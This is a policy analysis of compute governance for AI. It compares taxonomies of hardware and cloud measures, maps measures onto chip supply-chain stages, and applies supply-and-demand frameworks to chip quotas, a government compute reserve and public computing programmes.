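The immature mechanisms matter most for treaties. The April paper considers domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a multilateral treaty with its own verification body, and industry self-regulation. Domestic regulators can manage with billing records, identity checks and the power to suspend accounts, all of which are in use or close to it. For a multilateral treaty, Ansari names six core mechanisms:

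- on-chip metering
- proof of training
- a tamper-proof processor that supervises the AI chip
- off-switches in the hardware
- physical inspection
- controls on the chip supply chain

The first four require R&D, so Ansari's main conclusion, that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature, holds for four of the six. A treaty could start with the other two, although inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

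Time is another constraint. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If work had started in April 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Governments can insist on these mechanisms only while a few companies make nearly all the chips. In Ansari's scenarios, that leverage erodes by about 2032 in the pessimistic case and 2036 in the optimistic one. These dates are rough, but in the pessimistic case even the fastest rollout would finish only shortly before the leverage erodes.

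Some ratings are questionable. The summary table lists supply chain controls only as near-term, although the text rates restrictions on chipmaking equipment as deployable and ASML already operates under them. Compute licensing is rated deployable because of the EU's AI Act and Executive Order 14110, but these impose a duty to report and neither requires a licence for a training run. A cell in the table can therefore look filled when only a weaker measure than the one named exists.

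Readiness is only one possible second dimension. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) instead rate each measure by how much compute a violation must need for the measure to work.

### Fifteen of twenty for inference

Since training thresholds place no duties on inference, *Beyond Training* examines what a regulator could use instead. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms build on technology in commercial use. The evidence comes from the documentation of Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI. These providers already count the text each request consumes, cap the number of requests and cut off customers who break their terms.

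The paper's top rating is easier to achieve than April's, although the paper describes the two scales as identical. "Currently deployable" now means that a major provider has the underlying technology in production, even if the complete governance mechanism does not exist. By that standard, on-chip metering might have scored higher in April, because the H100 already has counters that track operations. So the fifteen are not directly comparable with the April figures.

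Robustness varies much more than readiness. *Beyond Training* tests each mechanism against adversaries at three levels of capability and in four roles (developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner, who retrains a finished model). Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, but none is adequate against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure, and seventeen are outright inadequate. All seven enforcement mechanisms are deployable, yet a moderately capable fine-tuner can defeat output filtering by retraining the model so it no longer triggers the filter. A separate filter that the provider runs outside the model may still work.

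Many of the fifteen aren't compute measures on the narrower reading adopted earlier. Seven of them act on what a model produces or does: output filters, source citations, exposure of the model's reasoning, evaluation reports, signatures on its calls to other software, permissions for its actions, and sandboxes. These seven include all four deployable verification mechanisms. The other three verification mechanisms would verify the computation itself, for example with a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an output, but one is near-term and two require R&D. The verification row for inference therefore contains no deployable compute measures.

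Location raises a similar problem. The paper rates tracking and restricting where inference happens as deployable, but finds that both depend on tracking the location of chips, which the April paper rated near-term at best. Today's providers can set and log the region that handles a request, but they cannot prove which machine processed it.

The settings differ slightly from those in April. *Beyond Training* merges the two kinds of international agreement and adds marketplaces, meaning cloud platforms that give customers access to other companies' models. It then asks which mechanisms would be a main lever in each setting:

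| Setting | Main levers | Which functions dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | 7 | Five are enforcement |
| International agreement | 5 | Three are verification |
| Industry self-regulation | 1 | Exposure of the model's reasoning, a form of verification |
| Marketplaces | 10 | Seven are enforcement |

Verification matters more between states because they can set up a shared authority to check each other's attestations. In self-regulation, three verification mechanisms cannot be used because companies that set their own standards have no independent verifier. A function can have many mechanisms available to one authority and be nearly useless to another. A list organized only by function would not show this difference.

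### What the second rater checked

For the September paper, an engineer with no earlier involvement re-rated seven randomly chosen mechanisms without seeing the original ratings. The two raters agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on two. Corrected for chance, that gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 in its unweighted form. The figure can be rebuilt from the ratings. The author rated five mechanisms deployable, one near-term and one as requiring R&D, while the engineer's ratings split three, three and one:

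Chance agreement = (5 × 3 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 1) / 49 = 19/49

κ = (5/7 − 19/49) / (1 − 19/49) = 16/30 ≈ 0.53

*Beyond Training* gives a weighted kappa of 0.74 as its headline result. This version of kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so two one-step differences lower it only slightly. The paper specified this version in advance and acknowledges that the result is fragile, because with seven mechanisms, changing one rating moves the weighted figure by roughly 0.13.

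The two disagreements are more informative than either number. Both concerned verification mechanisms that the author had rated deployable and the engineer had rated near-term. One mechanism signs a model's calls to other software, and the engineer wanted the complete chain of evidence in production, not just the signature. The other exposes the model's reasoning, and the engineer was unsure whether anyone could trust the exposed text. With the engineer's ratings, the headline figure would be thirteen of twenty, and only two verification mechanisms would count as deployable.

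The agreement figures give some support to the readiness ratings but none to the sorting under the three headings, which the check didn't cover. The April taxonomy had no second rater, and it contains cases on which readers would probably disagree. Ansari lists under verification a chip that slows down or stops when a regulator doesn't renew its licence, but lists "remote performance degradation and disablement", which works in practically the same way, under enforcement. Ansari also puts control of training runs by several parties under verification, whereas Sastry and colleagues had it under enforcement.

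### Where allocation went

The April taxonomy keeps only the restrictive part of allocation, listing export controls under enforcement. Neither taxonomy has a category for chip factory subsidies or public computing for researchers.

Questions about compliance assume that a rule already exists, so leaving out allocation is as reasonable here as it was for Al Ramiah and colleagues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly leaves out benefit sharing, enforcement and scientific collaboration.

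The omission hides how the remaining measures distribute compute. Ansari defines enforcement as acting against non-compliant behaviour, but a Chinese laboratory that cannot buy an American chip may have broken no rule. Export controls determine who gets compute, and classifying them as enforcement makes them look like a response to misconduct.

The taxonomy also has no category for access to technology, which a treaty may need to offer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a common model for AI proposals, combines inspections with a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote control over them, and mentions a proposal for an international access initiative comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank. Both points appear in the discussion of politics and institutions rather than in the taxonomy. A negotiator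 who used the three headings as a checklist could complete it and still have nothing to offer the countries that must consent to inspections.

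## What does sorting by supply chain stage show?

Another way to sort compute measures is by the supply chain stage where they act. An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it, and a government can intervene at each point. The usual list of stages is chipmaking equipment, chip design, fabrication, memory and packaging, sale, the data center, cloud rental, the training run, inference, and the chip's retirement or second-hand sale. These stages would exist even if no government had ever regulated compute, whereas the categories of visibility, allocation and enforcement came from sorting existing proposals. A stage with no measures is therefore somewhat better evidence of a gap than an empty category is.

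### Making the chip

ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking equipment because its rivals Nikon and Canon have no working equivalent to its extreme ultraviolet lithography, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. Export controls are the main measure at this stage. They work slowly because chipmakers keep the machines they already have. Sastry and colleagues cite reports that China stockpiled equipment in anticipation of controls. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, dates the first restrictions on equipment going to China to 2019, three years before the controls on AI chips.

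Nvidia dominates chip design. In 2025 the OECD put its share of the market for AI graphics processors above 80%. That figure excludes the chips that Google, Amazon and others design for themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips. In China, Nvidia had 54% of the market and Huawei 28%. Designers everywhere depend on specialised software, and three firms (Cadence, Synopsys and Arm) have more than 60% of that market. Any feature that a government wants inside a chip, such as a limit on linking it to other chips, has to be added at the design stage.

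The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does most contract chip fabrication, with 72.5% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026), which used the same data. These shares include chips for phones and cars, so they understate how concentrated AI chip fabrication is. In 2024, TSMC's management said that 99% of the world's AI chips used its technology. The usual governance measure at this stage is a subsidy for new factories, which take years to build.

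AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers mount right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. According to Counterpoint Research (2026), SK Hynix had 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (figures are rounded). Specialist companies used to do the packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel increasingly do it themselves for advanced chips. None of the ten test measures acts specifically on memory or packaging, although US export controls on China have covered high-bandwidth memory since December 2024.

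### Selling, housing and using it

Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data center revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures collected by Epoch AI. The other half came from many more buyers, and some chips pass through server builders and resellers on the way. Export controls, a chip registry and the prosecution of smugglers all apply at this stage. Chips that a company designs for its own use may never be sold, though Google planned to sell some of its chips to Anthropic in 2026.

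Most chips end up in the data centers of a few American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A data center also needs land, cooling water and electricity, its largest operating cost, so utilities and local planning authorities have a say at this stage and at no other on the list. Measures at this stage include construction limits and the reporting of large clusters.

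At the cloud stage, one party owns the compute and another uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* shows, and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. The three largest cloud providers have over 60% of the world market for cloud services of all kinds. Measures at this stage include customer identity checks and free computing time for researchers. Ansari points out that a customer refused by one provider can split a job among several others. Under one proposal, each provider would count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a compute threshold, without looking at the customer's data. Providers would still need to combine their counts to detect a split job.

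Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate, which its author calls tentative, covers research and inference as well as training. The rest probably serves smaller developers, openly published models, and systems such as those that recommend social media posts. Reporting duties at the training stage cover only the largest runs.

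Inference is the least concentrated stage, since anyone with suitable hardware can run a model whose developer has published its weights. It also uses most AI compute. Before ChatGPT's release, Amazon's cloud business estimated that inference made up 90% of its workload, and Google attributed 60% of its machine learning energy use from 2019 to 2021 to inference.

Very little is known about what happens to old chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of how many chips companies have sold, does not account for retirements. AI chips generally last several years, but their exact lifetimes are disputed.

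### Two life cycles on one list

The list of stages changes subject twice. It follows a chip from equipment to cloud rental, switches to a model at the training run, and returns to the chip at retirement. Sastry and colleagues describe the model's life cycle separately, as design, training, enhancement and deployment. Over its life, a chip works on many models, each of which runs on many chips. The two life cycles overlap in the data center, where an operator has both the hardware and the customer's job.

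Suppose that Nvidia orders a batch of 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second. TSMC fabricates them with ASML's machines and packages them with memory from SK Hynix. A cloud company in Texas buys the batch, for which it needs no export licence, and has it running about three months after delivery. A developer then rents all 10,000 chips to train a model. If they run at 40% of their top speed, they reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month:

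10^25 ÷ (10^4 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

After the run, the chips spend a few years on inference. The cloud company then sells them to another American firm to free space and electricity for newer hardware. The second owner can repeat the training run in the same 29 days. By then 10,000 old chips are of little interest to a leading developer, but a training run on them can still reach the European threshold because that threshold is fixed. Of the ten measures, only the proposed registry would record the resale. The revoked American order would not have required a report on the batch by itself, since its threshold for clusters was ten times the batch's computing capacity.

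A new user can also gain access to compute without a sale, and a registry of owners would not record the change. In 2026, for example, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center, equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, to its competitor Anthropic.

Following a model brings out other things. Suppose a developer designs one with 100 billion weights and plans to train it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per weight for each token, and inference takes two:

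Training: 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations

Inference: 2 × 10^11 operations per token

No compute measure applies during design, when the developer has used hardly any compute. But the design largely determines how much compute the training run will need, and in this case it keeps the total just under the European threshold. During training, the cloud provider can see a large customer running a month-long job. Enhancement, which includes fine-tuning and learning from human feedback, could pass for an ordinary small job, since it typically took far less compute than the main run when Sastry and colleagues described it in 2024.

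Once deployed, the model has to process 45 trillion tokens before inference has used as much compute as training, which takes 90 days at 500 billion tokens a day. The compute counted toward the threshold stays at 9 × 10^24 however long people use the model and however much compute each answer uses.

### Crowded stages, thin stages and delays

The ten test measures are spread unevenly across the stages. The delays in this table are rough estimates based on how long each stage takes.

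| Stage | Test measures | Delay before AI developers feel an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Export controls on equipment | Several years |
| Chip design | Limits on linking chips (proposed) | One or two years for a new design, then more while new chips replace old ones |
| Fabrication | Factory subsidies | Several years |
| Memory and packaging | None | Months, if a supplier had to stop deliveries |
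| Sale and resale | Export controls on AI chips; chip registry (proposed); prosecution of smugglers | Months |
| Data center | Construction limits; reporting of clusters | A year or more for construction limits |
| Cloud rental | Customer identity checks; public computing | Days for a refusal, longer for a new public machine |
| Training run | Reporting of training runs | None until an authority acts on a report |
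| Inference | None | Almost none, if a provider had to cut off a user |
| Retirement and second-hand sale | None | Years |

Measures early in the chain involve few companies but take years to have an effect. For example, restricting ASML's sales of chipmaking machines would do little to help a government stop a training run next month. Later measures can work within days, but they have to reach many more people.

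A change in chip design may spread faster than the long life of chips suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year and no chips retired, the share of the stock more than *t* years old would be:

share older than *t* years = (1/3)^*t*

If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year, a feature required on every new chip would cover two-thirds of it after one year and eight-ninths after two. That is faster than the four years Ansari cites for on-chip mechanisms to spread, excluding development time. But investment in chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so the stock is unlikely to keep tripling for long.

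The sale stage has three measures, the most of any stage, but export controls are the only rules in force there. The registry is only a proposal, and prosecuting smugglers is a way of enforcing the export controls.

Of the three stages with no test measure, inference is the most serious gap, and memory and packaging is the least. An AI chip is of little use without its memory, so controls on finished chips cover the memory inside them too. The second-hand gap involves a small share of all chips but still a large number. Companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If the stock tripled in 2024, as it did in 2025, about 2.2 million of those were more than two years old, enough for 220 batches like the one described above. The lack of measures for second-hand chips matters little to a government concerned with the very largest training runs, but it matters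 a good deal to one that wants to know about every run above 10^25 operations.

### The inference gap

*Beyond Training* compares the European threshold, the revoked American order and the UK's non-statutory code of practice for frontier AI. It finds all three "silent" on inference because whether a duty applies depends on training compute. The finding matters least for the UK, where the AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, not under statute. In Europe, some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, continue after release, but they apply to models that crossed the threshold during training. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it must first identify the model.

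Capability increasingly comes from what happens after training, and Ansari describes three ways this happens. A model can produce many answers and pick the best, or reason at length before answering. Developers can build a model into an agent, which uses software tools and keeps a memory over many steps. They can also compress a capable model until it runs on consumer hardware. Ansari concludes that training compute does not determine the capability of the leading systems. This is true in the sense that training compute alone no longer determines what a model can do, but it still matters, since the leading developers keep buying more of it.

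A threshold for inference compute would address only part of this. Long reasoning and agents use more compute, often in data centers where a provider can measure it. But compression reduces the compute needed and lets models run on devices that no provider oversees.

Developers also have ways to stay below a training threshold on purpose. Ansari takes four from the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos:

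- fine-tuning a smaller model that someone has already trained
- reusing components of existing models
- expanding an existing model
- spending more compute on inference than would normally be optimal

Only the last requires no additional training. Ansari gives the example of a capability that would need 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that compensates with repeated sampling or longer reasoning. These numbers are illustrative, but if they are roughly right, the second model would have used a tenth of the compute at which the European threshold applies.

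Existing measures would be hard to extend to inference. For training, a provider checks a small number of large customers who commit to long jobs, whereas inference consists of vast numbers of small requests, many of them from other software. Monitoring these requests would also intrude more on privacy, because it reveals what individual people ask a model. And when someone runs a published model on their own machine, no provider can check what they do with it.

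The inference gap is also limited to the model's life cycle. Export controls on AI chips don't depend on whether the buyer wants the chips for training or inference, so a government that only wants to keep advanced chips from a rival has no such gap. The gap affects governments that want to know about dangerous models, because no duty begins when someone starts running a model on a very large scale.

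A common reply is that training thresholds are still useful as a first filter. Ansari agrees, and so does CeSIA's *Governance Targets*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, which recommends using thresholds to decide which models need a closer look. Even Erben and colleagues, whose defence of the European threshold is the most detailed that Ansari cites, limit their argument to training and treat enforcement at the inference stage as an open problem. But the researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is too unstable to rely on.

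The reply seems right, but it doesn't close the gap. A later evaluation can clear a harmless model that the filter picks out, but a dangerous model that the filter misses may never be evaluated, and inference scaling makes such misses more likely. A much lower threshold would burden many harmless models, so it would probably be better to keep the present one and add a separate check after release, based on how widely people use a model or how it performs in tests.

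### Strengths and weaknesses of the sort

Sorting by stage is most useful for turning a vague proposal into a list of firms and authorities to deal with. Restricting lithography machines means persuading ASML and the Dutch government, restricting data centers means persuading the utility and the local planning authority, and restricting chip exports means persuading the US Commerce Department. The OECD finds high concentration and high barriers to entry at each level of the chain, so the list of firms is usually short. Sorting by stage also reveals a gap at the inference stage, where it is hard to name a responsible regulator at all.

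But a measure's stage doesn't show its purpose. Like the allocation heading, a single stage can include both restrictions and support. Customer identity checks and free computing for researchers both fall under the cloud stage, and a subsidy for chip factories would fall under the same stage as a cap on how many chips they may make.

Measures that span several stages are also hard to sort. A registry would cover a chip from fabrication to scrapping. The chip designer implements limits on linking chips, but the effect appears in the training run. The American rule of November 2026 applies to exports, yet whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on who will use the data center. One solution is to file each measure under the stage of the company that has to comply, and to note separately where the measure is meant to have its effect. Sorting by intended effect gives the training run much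 more coverage than the table suggests, because chip export controls and linking limits are both aimed at it.

Sorting by stage also assumes that different companies occupy different stages. When Oracle buys chips from Nvidia and rents them to OpenAI, each transaction leaves a record that a regulator can inspect. But Google designs chips, owns data centers, trains models and serves them to the public. Rules about sales or cloud customers cover much less of this activity because it happens inside one company.

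### Displacement between stages

Pressure at one stage often moves activity to another, and Egan describes several cases. American controls on chip sales have led to smuggling, and China is investing in its own supply chain, with close to $100 billion in one state fund. China also responded further up the chain by restricting exports of raw materials that chipmakers need.

Recent market figures fit this account. SMIC's revenue rose by 20% in the second quarter of 2026 alone. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, went from 4% to 10% of the market for ordinary memory in a year, according to Counterpoint Research. These figures don't prove the account, because China was pursuing independence in chips long before October 2022 and the whole memory market was booming. Counterpoint's figures for high-bandwidth memory, the kind AI chips need, still include no Chinese company.

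Data centers move as well. Egan warns that power shortages and slow permitting in the United States favor countries with plenty of energy and lighter regulation. The United Arab Emirates plans a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, under an agreement that would let it import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. For comparison, all the data centers OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 had a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts.

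Measures that apply at one point in a model's life can also shift activity elsewhere. A training threshold gives developers a reason to rely more on inference, and strict checks by cloud providers give users a reason to run published models themselves.

A list of stages doesn't show these movements, because it puts each measure under one stage and doesn't record where the activity goes next. An analyst has to add that separately, and whether a movement counts as a failure depends on the goal. If New York's moratorium leads a company to build in another state, New York has still protected its own grid, but the move doesn't reduce the world's AI compute.

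## What do supply side and demand side mean for compute?

American export controls limited what Nvidia could sell to China but didn't reduce Chinese companies' demand for the chips, so some of the activity moved elsewhere. Separating the supply side from the demand side should help explain such cases, because a measure can affect one without changing the other. But authors use these terms for at least three different distinctions, and several measures count as supply side under one and demand side under another.

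### Three meanings of the pair

In economics, supply-side measures act on those who produce and provide compute, and demand-side measures act on those who buy and use it. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of a 2025 report on digital development, follows this division. Its supply section covers chipmakers, cloud companies and the temporary pauses on new data centers in Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore. Its demand section covers whether users buy or rent hardware. Under this division, a subsidy that helps small firms rent compute is a demand-side measure.

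Even with this meaning, a measure can be both supply side and demand side, because compute passes through more than one market. A cloud company, for example, buys chips and sells computing time. New York's moratorium reduces both the supply of computing time and the demand for chips.

In export control, supply-side measures restrict sellers, while demand-side measures check or deter buyers. Tech Policy Press' *Closing the Loopholes* describes a proposal of each kind. The demand-side proposal would require strict checks on anyone seeking large quantities of exported chips. The supply-side proposal, from Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, would let only pre-approved chip sellers and logistics companies operate. An American rule described in Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* makes exporters screen their buyers, and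 its licence conditions also restrict who may rent the exported chips remotely. The legal duty falls on the seller even when the check is on the buyer, so the classification depends on whether an author sorts measures by who must comply or by who might be refused.

In national strategy, the supply side means building capacity, and the demand side means making sure people can use it. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) separates capacity from effectiveness, which includes skills and access. This distinction only roughly matches supply and demand, since the OECD counts use as part of capacity. The Atlantic Council's *Computing to win* warns that if a country acquires enough compute but lacks the skills to use it, more public investment may bring no more public benefit.

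Four of the ten test measures show how much depends on the meaning:

| Measure | Economics | Export control | National strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on building data centers | Supply of computing time, or demand for chips | Neither | Supply |
| Customer identity checks | Supply, because the provider must comply | Demand, because the check is on the buyer | Neither |
| Public computing for researchers | Supply if the government builds a machine, demand if it hands out vouchers | Neither | Both |
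| Prosecution of chip smugglers | Supply, because smugglers sell chips | Either, depending on the defendant | Neither |

The 2026 smuggling cases involve both the supply side and the demand side. The men affiliated with Super Micro worked on the seller's side, while Megaspeed, which is under investigation over diverted Nvidia chips, would be a buyer.

Both economists and export control specialists would usually call export controls on AI chips supply-side measures. That label is right for the Chinese market but doubtful for the world market, because when Nvidia can sell every chip it gets, a ban on sales to China removes some customers and leaves more chips for the rest.

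### Adding restrictive and supportive

Climate researchers use the economic meaning of supply and demand to sort policies into four types. Vox's *It’s time to think seriously about cutting off the supply* explains the version that Fergus Green and Richard Denniss published in 2018, in which a policy acts on either supply or demand and is either restrictive or supportive. Quotas on fossil fuel production restrict supply, and carbon prices restrict demand. Subsidies for renewable energy support the supply of alternatives, and subsidies for efficient appliances support demand by encouraging people to buy them.

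For compute, the four cells contain roughly the following:

| | Supply side | Demand side |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | Export controls on chipmaking equipment and AI chips; limits on building data centers; hardware limits on linking chips | Customer identity checks; prosecution of people who buy for banned users |
| Supportive | Subsidies for chip factories; publicly owned machines | Vouchers for computing time; training for users |

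This table puts identity checks on the demand side because they work by turning buyers away. It has no cell for a chip registry or reports to government, since information alone neither restricts nor supports anyone. The table therefore can't replace a scheme that has a heading for visibility.

Using their grid, Green and Denniss found that climate policy discussions almost always left out restrictions on fossil fuel supply, although governments routinely restrict both supply and demand in other areas. Australia's campaign against smoking, for example, combined licensing rules for sellers with public education and warnings on packs. They could see this gap because the grid's cells come from crossing two general distinctions rather than from sorting existing policies.

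In compute policy, the same cell has the most measures, four of the ten. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly observes that governments have used compute governance mainly to keep advanced AI from America's adversaries.

The comparison with climate policy does not hold for the supportive row. In climate policy, the supported products are alternatives to fossil fuels, so all four cells are meant to reduce fossil fuel use. In the compute table, the supportive measures increase what the restrictive ones reduce. A government with entries in all four cells may therefore have a balanced policy, or its measures may counteract each other.

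Even climate authors don't always agree on which cell a policy belongs in. Vox lists declining caps on emissions as restrictions on demand, whereas *An Economist's Case for Restrictive Supply Side Policies* (Paul and Moe, 2023) includes a carbon cap among its ten supply-side policies. The paper's glossary calls investment in energy efficiency supportive, but the paper later counts it among the policies that suppress demand for fossil fuels. Both descriptions are reasonable, because efficiency supports one product at the expense of another. An author who applies the grid to compute should say exactly what a measure supports or restricts.

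### What a production quota would do

A quota on chip production is the simplest restriction on supply. Sastry and colleagues discuss having a regulator limit how much AI compute manufacturers may produce each year, as a way to slow AI progress.

Its effect on prices depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity that buyers want divided by the percentage change in price. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a quota cuts chip output by 10% and the elasticity is −0.5:

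change in price ≈ −10% ÷ −0.5 = +20%

The price has to rise by roughly 20% before buyers want only as many chips as the quota allows. (The formula is exact only for small changes. If the elasticity stayed at −0.5 throughout, the rise would be about 23%.)

Buyers who cannot pay more lose access first. A university laboratory with a fixed grant of $1.2 million could buy 40 chips at $30,000 each, but only 33 at $36,000. It loses about 17% of its chips, although total output fell by only 10%. A company that expects large profits from its next model may pay the higher price and barely reduce its order. Companies that already own many chips lose least, since the quota applies only to new ones.

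Chips are also rationed by means other than price. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that during the shortage of 2026, rivals formed alliances to get compute and executives personally intervened over which projects came first. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that startups that rent and resell computing capacity were finding it harder to get enough. A quota would add to such a shortage, but sellers and their largest customers would still decide who got the chips. Sastry and colleagues note that a quota by itself lets a government influence that choice only by pricing some buyers out. Whether a developer was priced out would depend on how much money it had, not on how careful it was.

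Estimates of demand for language models give a rough check on the −0.5 figure. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated short-run elasticities just above one, in size, for the use of these models. Demand for chips should respond less to chip prices, because chips are only part of the cost of running a model. If chips made up half the cost, and providers could not replace them and passed every cost change on to customers, an elasticity of about −1 for models would imply about −0.5 for chips. If the elasticity for chips were instead −1, the same quota would raise the price by only about 10%.

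The elasticity also affects whether chipmakers would oppose the quota. At −0.5, they would together earn about 8% more revenue from 10% fewer chips (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08), and might welcome it. Sastry and colleagues instead expect the quota to lower chipmakers' profits and provoke lasting opposition, because chipmakers in such a concentrated market can already set their prices. But a company with that power would keep raising its price as long as demand was so insensitive, since it would earn more from fewer chips. An elasticity of −0.5 is therefore more plausible in the short run, during a shortage, than over the long run.

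Another objection is that chipmakers would build fewer factories if they expected a quota to last, so lifting it might bring no extra chips for several years. Many governments are also paying for more factories, and a quota would undo the effect of that spending.

A 10% quota would also do little to slow AI. If the world's stock of compute would otherwise triple in a year, as it did in 2025, it would instead grow to 2.8 times its size under the quota. At that rate, it would triple about three and a half weeks late. A quota would have to be far stricter to gain much time, and it would affect prices correspondingly more.

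### The government compute reserve

Sastry and colleagues propose a compute reserve instead. One or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chipmakers' most advanced chips at market prices. They would then resell the chips, or rent out time on them, at whatever pace they thought safe. In the United States, the Defense Production Act might allow the government's orders to go first. Chipmakers could still sell everything they made, so they would still have a reason to build factories.

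In one example, the reserve would review the evidence every six months. If it concluded that AI was developing somewhat too fast for society to adapt, it could fill half of every recent order and hold the other half for at least another six months. The chips it held could earn back some of their cost through graphics rendering or less risky AI projects. Unlike a quota, a reserve could also refuse to supply large numbers of chips to buyers it had not vetted.

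This control over buyers is also the main objection to the reserve, because a few officials could decide which companies and countries get advanced chips and how fast an entire technology develops. Sastry and colleagues leave open whether anyone should have that power. The reserve would also add to demand and so probably raise prices, although such a large customer might negotiate discounts. It would need a great deal of money up front, and that objection has become stronger as spending on chips has grown since 2024.

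Sastry and colleagues cite the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil exporters' organisation OPEC and central banks as evidence that a compute reserve is feasible. One weakness in the comparison with oil is that, as Anton Leicht points out in *Datacenter Delusions*, a country can stockpile petroleum but not AI tokens. Stored oil is still useful next year, whereas unused chip time is lost and chips lose value as better ones appear. A reserve's operators would therefore have to keep its chips busy while preventing that work from speeding up the development the reserve was meant to slow.

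The reserve doesn't fit into a single cell of the grid, because it is an enormous buyer of chips, restricts supply while it holds them back, and expands supply when it releases them. The Atlantic Council suggests a different kind of "strategic reserve", in which compute is set aside to keep critical public research running in an emergency. That would be a supportive measure.

### Public computing and whether anyone can use it

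Public computing is the main supportive measure among the ten. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, interviewed more than twenty policymakers and experts and sorted public programmes into four families:

| Family | Example | Main effect | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct provision, general-purpose | US Department of Energy supercomputers | Adds supply | May spread money too thinly over different types of computing |
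| Direct provision, AI-focused | The UK's AI Research Resource | Adds supply | May entrench monopolies without other measures to shape the market |
| Decentralised provision | China's network of city-owned data centers | Adds supply | Untested at national scale with very large investments |
| Market-based provision | Vouchers under the IndiaAI mission | Adds demand | May simply subsidise established companies |

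The third column, which is not part of Davies and Vipra's scheme, applies the economic meaning of the two terms. It helps to explain their worry about vouchers. When cloud companies have no spare capacity, vouchers create no new chips, so the holders outbid other customers and prices rise. With a price elasticity of demand of −0.5 and a fixed supply, vouchers that raised demand by 5% would raise prices by about 10%. Much of the public money would then go to the cloud companies. Building a machine avoids this only if it leads to more chips being made, because otherwise the government is also bidding for the existing ones.

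Another criticism is that governments build capacity that people can't use or don't need. Sastry and colleagues note that extra compute needs people who can use it, and Davies and Vipra recommend planning infrastructure and skills together. The World Bank lists limited local demand and a lack of cloud expertise among the barriers to investment in poorer countries. It also stresses that countries can trade compute across borders, so renting abroad may be better than building a data center that would be half empty.

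Leicht applies this criticism to richer countries. A government might want compute for sensitive or time-critical services, for all of its country's inference, or for training specialised or leading models. These aims need different chips and levels of security. In Leicht's view, most of the mid-sized powers then planning to build 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents had not chosen among these aims. A country that wanted to run all its inference at home would often pay more than foreign suppliers charge. It would then also have to create demand, by subsidising the price or requiring domestic customers to use its data centers.

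The chip shortage of 2026 has weakened part of this argument. Leicht was writing in 2025, after periods of low rental prices, but a country with spare chips during the shortage could probably have rented them out. Even in a shortage, though, some buyers may have more computing power than they can use. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who say that some AI startups rented too many servers and are quietly looking for someone to take them over. If companies that specialise in AI misjudge their needs, ministries probably will too. And renting chips to foreign companies may recover the money, but it doesn't help the local researchers they were bought for.

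The four-way grid can miss this failure, because a new supercomputer fills the cell for supportive supply whether or not anyone is trained to use it. The meaning used in national strategies is better here, because it separates capacity from use.

### Measures that reduce the motive to acquire compute

Measures in the restrictive demand cell, such as identity checks and prosecutions, stop certain people from getting compute or make it riskier for them to try, but don't make them want it any less. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that rapidly growing demand is one reason export controls are hard to enforce.

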